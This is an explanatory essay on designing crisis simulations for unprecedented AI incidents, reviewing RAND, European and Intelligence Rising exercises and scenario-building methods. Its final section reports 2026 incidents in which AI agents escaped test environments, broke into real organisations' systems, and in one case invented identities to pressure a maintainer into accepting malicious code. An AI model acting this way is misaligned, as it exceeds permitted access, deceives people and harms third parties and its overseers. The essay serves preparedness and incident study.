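# Designing crisis simulations for AI incidents that have never happened

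## What a crisis simulation is, and what changes when the incident is new

A crisis simulation is a rehearsal in which people respond to an invented emergency, to practise for a real one or to find gaps in their plans. Armies, emergency services and businesses have long used them. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now run them for emergencies involving artificial intelligence, including some that have never happened. One simulation, which the American research organisation RAND first ran in spring 2025, begins with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. The participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis, and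 are not told who carried out the attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that all four groups who played this scenario argued over who was responsible, because their response depended on it. If China had attacked, players saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had attacked, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped its operators' control, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A few measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The players had not worked out the answer when the organisers, following the script, moved the game forward a week and revealed that AI agents, programs that act without step-by-step human direction, were spreading through the world's digital systems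 for reasons nobody knew.

RAND's series continues, most recently with a biological scenario in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA has held a four-hour exercise that, according to SecurityWeek, drew more than 50 AI experts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. When Curi reported that AI executives were privately gaming out the aftermath of a catastrophe (*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises.

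### Kinds of exercise

The usual American definitions come from *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people say what they would do as a fictional crisis unfolds. In its simplest form, the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced form, prewritten messages keep changing the scenario. In a functional exercise, managers and staff make decisions and give orders in real time, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated.

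A wargame is an exercise in which opposing or competing players make choices that change what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) departs from an older NATO definition because that definition covered rules, data and procedures but left out the players' decisions. RAND's exercise is a tabletop by this definition, because the news in the second turn is the same whatever the players chose in the first, although RAND has also called it a game.

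Red teaming typically means rigorously challenging an organisation's plans and assumptions, according to the UK Resilience Academy's notice of the Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook*. A red-team scenario is a story written to do this, and organisers can play it out in any of the formats above. It differs from a red cell, which is the group of people who play the adversary or, in some AI exercises, the AI system.

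Suppose a power company lets an AI agent balance its grid. The company's emergency plan is to disconnect the agent and run the grid by hand.

| Form | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | A facilitator tells managers that the agent has changed settings at three substations. They discuss who may order the disconnection and whom to warn. |
| Functional exercise | Control-room staff work against the clock, issuing orders and making calls. Organisers answer the phone as the regulator and the neighbouring grid. Nobody touches a real breaker. |
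| Wargame | A second team plays the agent. When the managers disconnect it, that team picks a counter-move, and an umpire decides how far it succeeds. |
| Red-team scenario | A critic notices that the plan needs engineers who can run the grid by hand, and sets the story on a holiday weekend when none is on duty. |

### The parts of an exercise

Designers start by deciding what the simulation is for. RAND wanted to learn which questions would trouble officials in an AI crisis, what capabilities they would wish for and what plans should be written. Designers use the purpose to write the scenario, which consists of the starting situation and the events planned to follow from it, and then to choose the players. RAND had ten to sixteen players at the table.

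During play, players receive injects, which are news, intelligence or events that move the story on. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, give e-mails and news articles as typical forms. A control cell of organisers releases the injects, answers players' questions and keeps the exercise running. It may be one person or, in the largest military games, hundreds. In a functional exercise, the organisers usually work from what FEMA calls a Master Scenario Events List, which helps them keep players' activity within bounds and directed towards the objectives.

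Adjudication means deciding what results from the players' actions. If the players cut off a data centre, somebody has to decide whether the agents inside it are now trapped. The UK Ministry of Defence wants adjudicators to use a light touch, since they can otherwise become a "dominant player". In a scripted tabletop, the writer makes many of these decisions before the exercise begins.

The debrief afterwards is a conversation about what happened and why. RAND's facilitator closes by asking players to reconsider their first responses. The final step is the after-action report, a written account of what happened and what should change as a result. FEMA combines it with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions.

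### What designers borrow from past events

Many exercises rework past events. Vykopal and colleagues note that Locked Shields and Cyber Europe, two large international cyber exercises, each use a background story that resembles a recent real crisis or attack. Their review also covers a tool that extracts attackers, victims and events from published articles about past incidents, then generates a new scenario from them. In *Catastrophic Disasters*, a lecture drawing on his work with his Harvard colleague Herman Leonard, Howitt (2012) argues that preparedness in general leans towards known dangers and the lessons of past experience. He acknowledges that measures governments took over SARS and bird flu greatly helped them deal with the H1N1 influenza. When an incident is new, the designer loses several distinct things that past incidents provide, and each loss damages a different part of the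 exercise.

One change is that designers cannot use past frequency to choose a scenario. A flood planner can look up how often the river has risen and choose a flood to match, but no such count exists for large AI disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem goes deeper, because analysts have not even thought of many of the events whose probability they would need to estimate. Designers therefore use other criteria. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control, in which AI systems act outside their operators' control and nobody can readily stop them, because the potential harm is very large by many accounts. They concede that it is unclear how this would happen. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which presents scenarios for analysis rather than play, aims for plausibility and lists five assumptions, including that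 developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. A sceptic can then reject a scenario by disputing a specific assumption. Neither approach establishes how likely a scenario is, and playing it doesn't either.

A new kind of incident also leaves writers without a timeline to draw on, whereas past outbreaks and intrusions give them some idea of what responders face on the second day and in the third week. The RAND exercise put one week between its two turns. Its players wanted international cooperation, judged that it would be difficult to arrange at the scenario's pace, and asked for plans that would let governments move faster. Their complaint about speed partly reflects the interval the writers chose. A month between turns might have given the players time to negotiate, while an hour would have been too short even for the committee meeting.

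The known effects of countermeasures matter most to the umpire. Between the world wars, the US Navy tested the accuracy of air attacks at sea and used the results to improve the rules of its games at the Naval War College, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. Umpires could then use measurements to rule on an air raid. No comparable record exists for countermeasures against agents that have spread across the world's networks. RAND's players proposed measures ranging from isolating one infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons. They did not know which would work, and an umpire would not have known either. In such cases, the designer must script the result, invent a rule for it or leave it open.

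A new kind of incident also has no experienced responders. LoBianco explains, in an account of Howitt and Leonard's work, that fire services and public health agencies build skill through training and repeated real events, and usually choose leaders who have performed well before. Howitt observes that in a true crisis no one is an expert on every aspect and no one has practised. RAND filled its 50 places with 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts. A former deputy secretary brings useful knowledge of how such a committee argues, but has never dealt with a rogue AI agent. Such players depend on the exercise's own briefer for technical facts, which increases the organisers' influence.

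Finally, there may be no agreed plan to test, although testing a plan is one of the main uses of a tabletop. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is already outside human control. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) quotes an attendee who said, after an exercise about a possible loss of control at an AI lab, that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. Without a plan, evaluators have nothing to mark the players against. Shamir and colleagues describe European sessions in which officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A designer who expects there to be no plan can change the purpose of the exercise and ask the players to draft one.

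### Three kinds of novelty

Few incidents take away all of this at once. Howitt and Leonard trace novelty to extreme scale, an unprecedented event, or several emergencies striking together. LoBianco illustrates these with the Los Angeles fires of early 2025, COVID-19, and the Japanese earthquake and tsunami that set off the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Howitt adds that an event may be new to the people who face it without being new to the world. A slightly different division is more useful for writing a scenario, because it shows which facts the writer will have to make up.

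A new kind of incident may still cause familiar harm. Utilities know how to restore water and power, so a scenario writer can take repair times and knock-on effects from ordinary outages and use them for one caused by an AI agent. The writer then has to invent how the cause behaves. Players may also mistake the new cause for one they know, as health authorities at first mistook COVID-19 for a more familiar kind of outbreak, an error that helped it spread. An exercise can test for that mistake only if the early injects allow players to make it.

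An incident can also be new because a familiar cause arrives at a new scale or speed. In the European sessions, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out a large number of cyberattacks. The officials all had some idea of what a cyberattack is, but they struggled to decide when many attacks become a national crisis. The writer of such a scenario can base the damage from each attack on real cases, but has to invent how many attacks arrive, how quickly, and when the defenders run out of people.

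The hardest case is an actor whose aims and abilities nobody knows. In the second turn of RAND's game, the AI did not communicate, and players asked for an analysis of its psychology and for rules of engagement. A red cell that plays a foreign navy can study that navy's doctrine and history, and may still miss something. Admiral Nimitz told the Naval War College in 1950 that its games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. He was complimenting his hosts, so the remark shouldn't be read as a careful tally, but the exception he named depended on what the enemy was willing to do. A red cell playing an AI has much less to study. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) mentions a real case, in which the company's models hacked a third party's infrastructure on their own in summer 2026. Such cases share only some features of the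 imagined incident.

### The writers supply the facts

Players in a flood exercise who think a ruling is wrong can point to the last flood, but players facing a new kind of incident have much less evidence to cite. The people who write the scenario decide how fast the AI agents spread and what stops them, and everyone then judges the players' responses against those decisions. This is the central difficulty in simulating an incident without precedent. The UK Ministry of Defence warns more generally that "presumptive answers" can enter a game's design and that the outcomes will then confirm them.

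In RAND's exercise, many players thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible given how far it had spread in the scenario, and therefore stressed building capabilities and resilience beforehand. That may be good advice, but the scenario's writers chose how far the agent spread. If they had made it depend on a dozen large data centres, the same players might have left convinced that a quick shutdown would work.

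The finding about attribution holds up better. The writers withheld the culprit's name, so players were bound to ask for it. But the possible answers called for opposing responses because of the players' own understanding of China, alliances and military force, which the writers had not invented. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might give players a way to attribute the attack quickly, or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing such runs would show how much players' choices depend on a supplied fact, but not which version of the fact is true.

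People outside an exercise can easily mistake its scenario for evidence of the threat. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, complains that news media made this mistake when they reported that AI companies were rehearsing for catastrophe, as he says they have in thirty years of debate about cybersecurity. His objection applies more to exercises that people cite as findings than to those meant as practice. Howitt recommends preparing for the unforeseen by developing skill in diagnosis, improvisation and collaboration. A group can improve at all three while working on invented facts, as long as its members do not come to believe them.

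## Choosing the purpose, the players and the format

Designers need to decide what an exercise is for before they write any of it, because invented facts do more harm in some exercises than in others. AI exercises have five common purposes: finding problems that nobody has listed, testing a plan, training people, doing research and persuading people. These call for different players and different behaviour from the facilitator, so an exercise with two purposes usually serves at least one badly.

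### Five purposes

The power company from the earlier example plans to disconnect its AI agent in an emergency and run the grid by hand. If the managers suspect that the plan has gaps they haven't thought of, they can bring together people from across the company, describe an incident in loose terms and let them argue. Somebody from the legal department may ask whether the contract with the agent's supplier allows the company to disconnect it. The facilitator should let such digressions run, because they can raise questions the organisers didn't know to put on the agenda.

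A session to test the plan has to be much more focused. The players have to be the people who would carry out the plan, and the incident has to be one that it covers. The evaluators also need a standard written beforehand, such as the shift manager ordering the disconnection within ten minutes. If the group spends half an hour on the supplier's contract, the evaluators won't learn whether the manager can meet that standard.

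Training the shift manager takes repetition and a coach who stops the exercise when the manager makes a mistake and explains what to do instead. This coaching would spoil a test, since no coach will be in the control room during a real incident. Testing can also spoil training, because staff who know their employer is marking them have a reason to hide the confusion that a trainer most needs to see.

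To test whether managers disconnect the agent sooner when they think a hacker controls it than when they think it is malfunctioning, a researcher needs many groups, a scenario that differs only in the suspected cause, and a facilitator who gives every group the same help. If the aim is to find unknown problems, it is sensible to change the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario and its suggested options to sharpen the discussion, but two groups may therefore have responded differently because they read different versions.

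An engineer who wants the board to pay for manual controls could stage a blackout that only manual controls would have prevented. This may convince the board, and the engineer may be right, but the board's reaction is not evidence that such a blackout is likely or that manual controls are the best use of the money. Using an exercise to persuade people is fine if everybody knows that is its purpose, but presenting it later as research is misleading.

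*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a scheme by Bartels for games that inform policy. The scheme sorts them by whether they are used to draw out experts' mental models of a problem, compare decisions under different conditions, look for new options, or judge players against a standard. All four types collect data, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish them from games meant mainly for teaching. Their own game, *Intelligence Rising*, is mainly for teaching, although they also use it to explore possible futures. This is a reasonable way to combine purposes, since the organisers design for one and treat what they learn about the other as a by-product that needs checking elsewhere.

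### The AI companies' rehearsals

Two groups can prepare for the same emergency and rehearse almost entirely different things. Curi reported for Axios in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies anticipated a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Their planning, by Curi's account, focuses on the political reaction. RAND's players faced an attack on similar systems and wanted to know how to shut machines down safely.

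The planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down fast but would run into problems. Congress might lack the expertise, slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could hurt a fragile economy, and people could keep using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The work includes red-teaming for worst cases, but it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress quickly. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe.

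A scenario that prepares executives for the political response to an attack needs an angry committee chair, a draft bill and some opinion polls, but its writer can leave the attack vague. A scenario for the engineers who would have to contain an escaped agent needs a map of the network and a list of who holds which passwords, and very little about Congress. Executives who had practiced the political version several times might be very well prepared for a hearing and still not know whom to call on the first night of an incident.

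An OpenAI spokesperson described the company's practice more broadly, telling Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" to prepare for different circumstances, and that the company does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's report is good evidence of what executives were thinking about, but it does not rule out containment drills by other staff at the same companies.

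### The Day After format

RAND took its "Day After" format, which it had used in the 1990s for an exercise called *The Day After in Cyberspace*, and adapted it to AI crises. The purpose is to find out what senior people would need and not have. Smith and colleagues kept the format light so that they could repeat it with many kinds of audience. A session lasts two hours, takes ten to 16 players and requires no preparation from them. In the National Security Council version, it goes like this:

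1. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, opens a meeting of the Principals Committee. Each player takes a post, such as Secretary of State, and represents its interests without having to imitate anyone who has held it.
2. A subject-matter expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis, and answers their questions.
3. The facilitator leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences. The players consider courses of action from their fictional staffs and recommend a way forward to the president.
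4. A second briefing opens the second turn. The crisis has usually got worse, though sometimes it has only gone in an unexpected direction, and the players discuss what to do now.
5. The facilitator asks the players to look back at their first responses and judge them.
6. In some runs, the players also backcast, which means asking what somebody should have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

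Backcasting turns a complaint about the crisis into a proposal that people can examine today. In two of RAND's runs, players who wished they could switch off dangerous machines considered building shutdown switches into networked products. They then had to face the security and civil-rights problems these switches would create, and the difficulty of working with all the companies involved.

The organisers set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead. Unless the scenario specifies a change, politics, alliances and technical weaknesses stay roughly as they are today. RAND chose the short interval because AI improves quickly and the organisers wanted to see what a crisis could look like soon. Officials can also use the laws and institutions they know. But a near-future setting suits sudden shocks better than slow changes, such as a decade of growing dependence on AI. It also becomes outdated quickly.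 RAND set the rogue-agent scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone who runs it now has to move the date and check whether its assumptions about technology still hold.

In a two-hour session with 12 players, each player has less than ten minutes to speak on average, because the two briefings also take time. That is enough to say what they would want to know and which plan they wish existed, but not to write the plan. RAND's method fits this limit. A dedicated note-taker records the discussion, and analysts then compare notes from several runs to find the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted and the plans they thought the government should write.

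All the players also advise the same government, so if they recommend asking China for help, there is no China player who could refuse. This is probably what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, in which players answer questions about a prompt and their choices don't affect what follows. They recommend such games for gathering data quickly, and sometimes for working out which scenarios deserve a longer exercise.

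### What RAND's series covers

By autumn 2025, RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, according to Girven, a member of the team. Players had spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours in them, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at every intellectual task, although experts disagree about the definition.

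After-action reports on three of the scenarios cover 20 runs. Four of these used the rogue-agent scenario, and six used "Two Moonshots", in which US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the US government for direct support. Nobody has attacked anyone, so the players have to decide whether this is an emergency.

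Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that players' responses depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured faster and more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. All of them wanted a way to check the technical claims about China's timetable and in the company's announcement. A designer can use that request without deciding who was right about China. The balance of opinion among the players is much less informative, since inviting different people could have reversed it.

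The other ten runs, with 119 participants, used "Viral Uplift", a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed over whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Shenk and colleagues report that players still made better biological surveillance and early warning their highest priority. Such systems would also help against a virus that had nothing to do with AI, so this recommendation depends less than most on the scenario writers' assumptions.

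Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction, but also presents the runs as a growing body of data on how people reason under deep uncertainty. This second purpose requires more discipline. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once a scenario has enough runs, so that they can judge which policies are best. Repeated runs can show how consistently people choose a policy in the same scenario, but they can't establish whether the policy would work, however many groups choose it.

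### The FlowGPT exercises

The sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France used the same format, with 15 to 20 officials playing the cabinet in each. In the scenario, the state had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, the model that criminals were exploiting. To act against the company, ministers had to admit that their own oversight had failed and oppose something they had called a strategic asset.

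In the first turn, the players at least had a company to act against. The second turn introduced a competing open-weight model with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. A government can press a developer to restrict access to its model, but it has no comparable way to restrict copies that people have already downloaded. Shamir and colleagues write that this change removed the leverage available in the first turn.

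This simple design shows players which of their ideas still work once criminals can switch to an equally capable model. Restricting access to FlowGPT then does little, but better protection for hospitals and power stations helps against both models. A designer can use the same method in almost any scenario by identifying the person or organisation everyone is relying on and removing them in the second turn.

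Besides an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, the officials wanted reviews of how exposed their infrastructure was, because without them they could not decide what to protect first. They also wanted their own experts to evaluate AI models, since in the exercise they had to trust what the developer chose to tell them. Public funding and government contracts could give them a way to demand more information. For public communication, they found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. They wanted arrangements with other countries that could start working quickly, but debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a few close allies or more widely, potentially even with adversaries.

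The same six or so issues dominated in all three countries, partly because the writers had given every group a state-backed company and no independent way to evaluate its model. The requests for thresholds and infrastructure reviews are better evidence of shared concerns, because officials already faced those gaps in their real jobs.

### Longer games with rival teams

*Intelligence Rising* gives players much more power over the story. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried it in 2017 as a free-form role-play about AI strategy, and turned it into a structured game two years later. An early account, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), reported more than 30 events with three to 70 participants each. The *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge now lists a typical group as four to 12 players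 and a typical session as about four hours.

In the structured version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides which AI research to pursue. The research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries make others possible. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. Scores for military, diplomatic and cyber strength, and for money, affect whether actions succeed, and the results change the scores. The limit of two actions forces a team to neglect something, much as a real cabinet would. Because the teams compete, the exercise is a wargame, although its makers call it a tabletop exercise.

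Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarised what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Races to build advanced AI tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly reached international agreements that then came under strain, cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of the game. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and the developers thought this concern was growing.

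A two-hour discussion with a fixed second turn could not have produced an agreement that one side later broke. But the findings are the facilitators' reflections, gathered through structured questioning, and three of the four authors had helped develop the game. The rules also shape what players conclude. In one version, everybody loses if a team develops transformative AI with too little safety work, so players who come away believing that a careless race is dangerous have partly learned how the game is scored. That is acceptable in a teaching game, but it makes their conclusions a poor basis for estimating the danger. The authors also acknowledge that the strategic focus leaves no room to explore a cyber incident or a supply-chain failure in detail, so an emergency manager who wants to practise the first 48 hours of an incident needs a different exercise.

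The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, offers a game built around its scenario *AI 2027*, which describes AI systems that rapidly improve their successors. Its staff will run the game for other groups or let them run it themselves. In one session, announced in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, the game starts in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's leaders and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves, and are supposed to act as each realistically would.

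Turns last about 30 minutes and cover one to three months each, so a session of three to four hours could cover up to two years. RAND's rogue-agent exercise, by comparison, covers a week. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world and settles contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people in which a dice roll also set the AI's values. AI abilities grew at the pace of the published forecast, whether or not the group agreed with it. Players could explore how governments and companies might behave if the forecast were right, but they could not test the forecast by playing.

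| Exercise | Length | Players | Freedom of action | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Day After exercises | Two hours, in two turns | Ten to 16, usually advising one government | Players can recommend anything, but the writers have fixed the next turn | Which facts, capabilities and plans people find they lack |
| FlowGPT exercises | Two turns, in the Day After format | 15 to 20 senior officials, playing a cabinet | As above | Which measures depend on a developer that the government can influence |
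| *Intelligence Rising* | About four to five hours | Usually four to 12, in rival teams | Two open-ended policy actions a turn, plus research choices, all of which change the game | How races and agreements can develop under the game's rules |
| AI Futures Project exercise | About three to four hours | About a dozen, including someone who plays the AI | Wide, subject to the facilitator's rulings and dice | How different actors might behave if AI advanced as fast as the forecast |

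Longer exercises are not always better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that full-scale wargames, which last for days, are the best way to model complicated interactions but can take a year or more to plan and need many staff. An organiser with a year's budget might learn more from a dozen short sessions with different people, followed by one long game about the problem that kept coming up. A company testing its own shutdown plan could probably do it in half a day with eight well-chosen employees.

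### Whom to invite

Office-holders know unwritten things about their jobs, such as which colleague will object and whose signature takes a week. They also bring their real working relationships to the exercise. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, describes a NATO exercise in which national teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. According to one assessment, ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants were in Poland and others joined from their home countries, and they had trouble synchronising their responses across time zones. An exercise with a dozen analysts around one table would not have revealed that problem.

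RAND often had to use analysts in place of officials. Of its four rogue-agent groups, the third had one current or former official among 12 players, while the fourth was made up entirely of current or former officials. All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, so that question matters whether or not the players are officials. But if the third group had agreed to isolate every suspect data centre within an hour, we would have learned little about whether a government could do it. An analyst playing the Treasury Secretary can explain the Treasury's interests well but may not know whether its lawyers would approve the order, and won't have to defend the decision to Congress.

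How much it matters that analysts play in place of officials depends on the purpose of the exercise. Analysts may be better than officials at spotting problems that nobody has listed, because they are free to question how a department works. They are no use for testing whether that department can carry out its plan. If the purpose is training, the analysts gain skills that the officials need. When too few ministers can attend, the best solution may be to invite their deputies and private secretaries, who do much of the work in a crisis and are easier to book.

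Even a group made up of officials can be unrepresentative. RAND invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. It mixed technical experts with others, but looked for people whose offices dealt with AI, whose work AI might affect or who had shown an interest in it. In a real emergency, the official in charge might never have thought about a rogue AI agent. At least one run should include officials with no particular interest in the subject, and the briefer should explain it to them as if to a busy minister.

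Technical staff from AI companies can answer questions that officials cannot, and they learn something about government in return. In June 2024, companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia joined federal officials for the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants concluded that responding would take a different playbook from the one for an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). But a company's engineer has an interest in protecting their employer, and if the engineer acts as the neutral briefer, everyone else may accept the company's view of its own model as a fact of the scenario. It is better to make the engineer a player with information that officials have to ask for, so that officials can practise getting answers from a developer, which the European officials found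 hard.

Designers can easily forget to include infrastructure operators, because they do not normally sit on national security committees. RAND's players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable systems but did not know which ones those were or how to disconnect them safely, so they fell back on the government's standard list of critical sectors. A grid engineer could have told them that some of their ideas would cause the blackout they were trying to prevent. If there is no room for an engineer among the players, the control cell can keep one available by phone, but the players should have to think of calling the engineer themselves.

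People from business and civil society also deserve a place in the exercise. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on interviews and five RAND exercises to examine what such groups could do about AI risks. They point out that private firms do most frontier AI work and that many of the effects fall outside the state's direct control. In an exercise about a power cut, a hospital manager or a supermarket's logistics chief may have more to decide in the first six hours than a cabinet minister. Such people are also likely to ask what an official announcement means, and the cabinet should be able to answer them before broadcasting it.

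## Building a plausible incident without a precedent

Suppose a government wants to know what its ministers would lack in the first three days after an AI developer reports that copies of its agent may be running on outside servers, but cannot confirm it. Ministers and senior officials will hold a two-turn discussion to find problems that nobody has listed. The designers still have to work out how this could happen, in enough detail that a sceptical adviser won't immediately dismiss it.

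They can begin by breaking the incident into links and looking for a partial precedent for each, meaning a real event that shares some, but not all, of its features. Here there are five links:

1. The agent gets out of the environment in which its developer is testing it.
2. The developer fails to notice for a couple of weeks.
3. The agent gains the use of computers that belong to somebody else.
4. It copies its own model onto them.
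5. The copies keep running after the developer has shut down every copy on its own machines.

This method suits an incident that unfolds as a chain of separate steps. It is less useful for slow changes, such as officials forgetting how to do work they have handed to AI, because these have no obvious steps to separate. The method mainly helps writers see which links they are making up. At the start of 2026 they would have had to make up most of them, but events that summer supplied partial precedents for the first three.

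### The incidents of July and August 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and the models had gone looking for the answers to the test. They reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

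Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then announced it on 16 July. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity in its research systems on 19 July, and investigators connected the two events on 20 July.

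The gap between escape and alert was therefore 11 days, but OpenAI later published a chronology that includes earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs had left messages for one another in a shared software service, and some had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken over the shared service. The responders closed the gaps they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

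OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which agents entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the partner running the test environment had noticed. The review began on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day. These agents didn't have to break out of anything, because somebody had left internet access open by mistake, although the instructions told the model it had none. In the most serious incident, agents got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

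The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had set agents a hacking challenge 122 times and had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. One agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

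News coverage blurred some of these differences. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described two further OpenAI incidents disclosed on 4 August, including a break-in at a real website. It also counted AISI's agents among those "breaking out of safety tests", but AISI says its agents did not escape the test environment or try to. A scenario writer who relied on the headline would wrongly cite AISI's case as evidence for the first link instead of the third.

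### What the incidents are precedents for

All three organisations' accounts support the idea that agents can enter outside systems without being told to. They also give the writers a range for how long discovery can take, from three days at AISI to about three months at Anthropic. Hugging Face's initial uncertainty is a good precedent for a victim who can't tell whose AI has attacked it. OpenAI also had trouble keeping track of its own models. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

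None of this is a precedent for the last two links. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out. In all three organisations' main cases, the operator was still running the model and could end the test. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. A minister who hears that "this happened last summer" could easily conclude that AI models have already run on strangers' servers beyond their developers' control.

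The incidents are also a poor guide to how often such things happen. Agents took unauthorised action in about 8% of AISI's runs, but Anthropic found intrusions in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. The tasks, models and internet access all differed, and the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Neither figure would help estimate the risk from an agent that a bank uses to answer customers' letters.

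OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all concluded that the agents were trying to complete the tasks they had been given, and found no grand plan. When faced with evidence that a target was real, one Anthropic model stopped, another recognised that the system was real and carried on, and a third persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Somebody playing an AI could cite a real case to defend any of those choices.

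Scenario writers should date their facts as well as their guesses, because even the explanation of a documented event can change. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the model the aims and restraint its developer intended. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security as well as two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A scenario based on the July explanation would have treated better-sealed test environments as nearly the whole remedy.

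### Starting from what AI can do in tests

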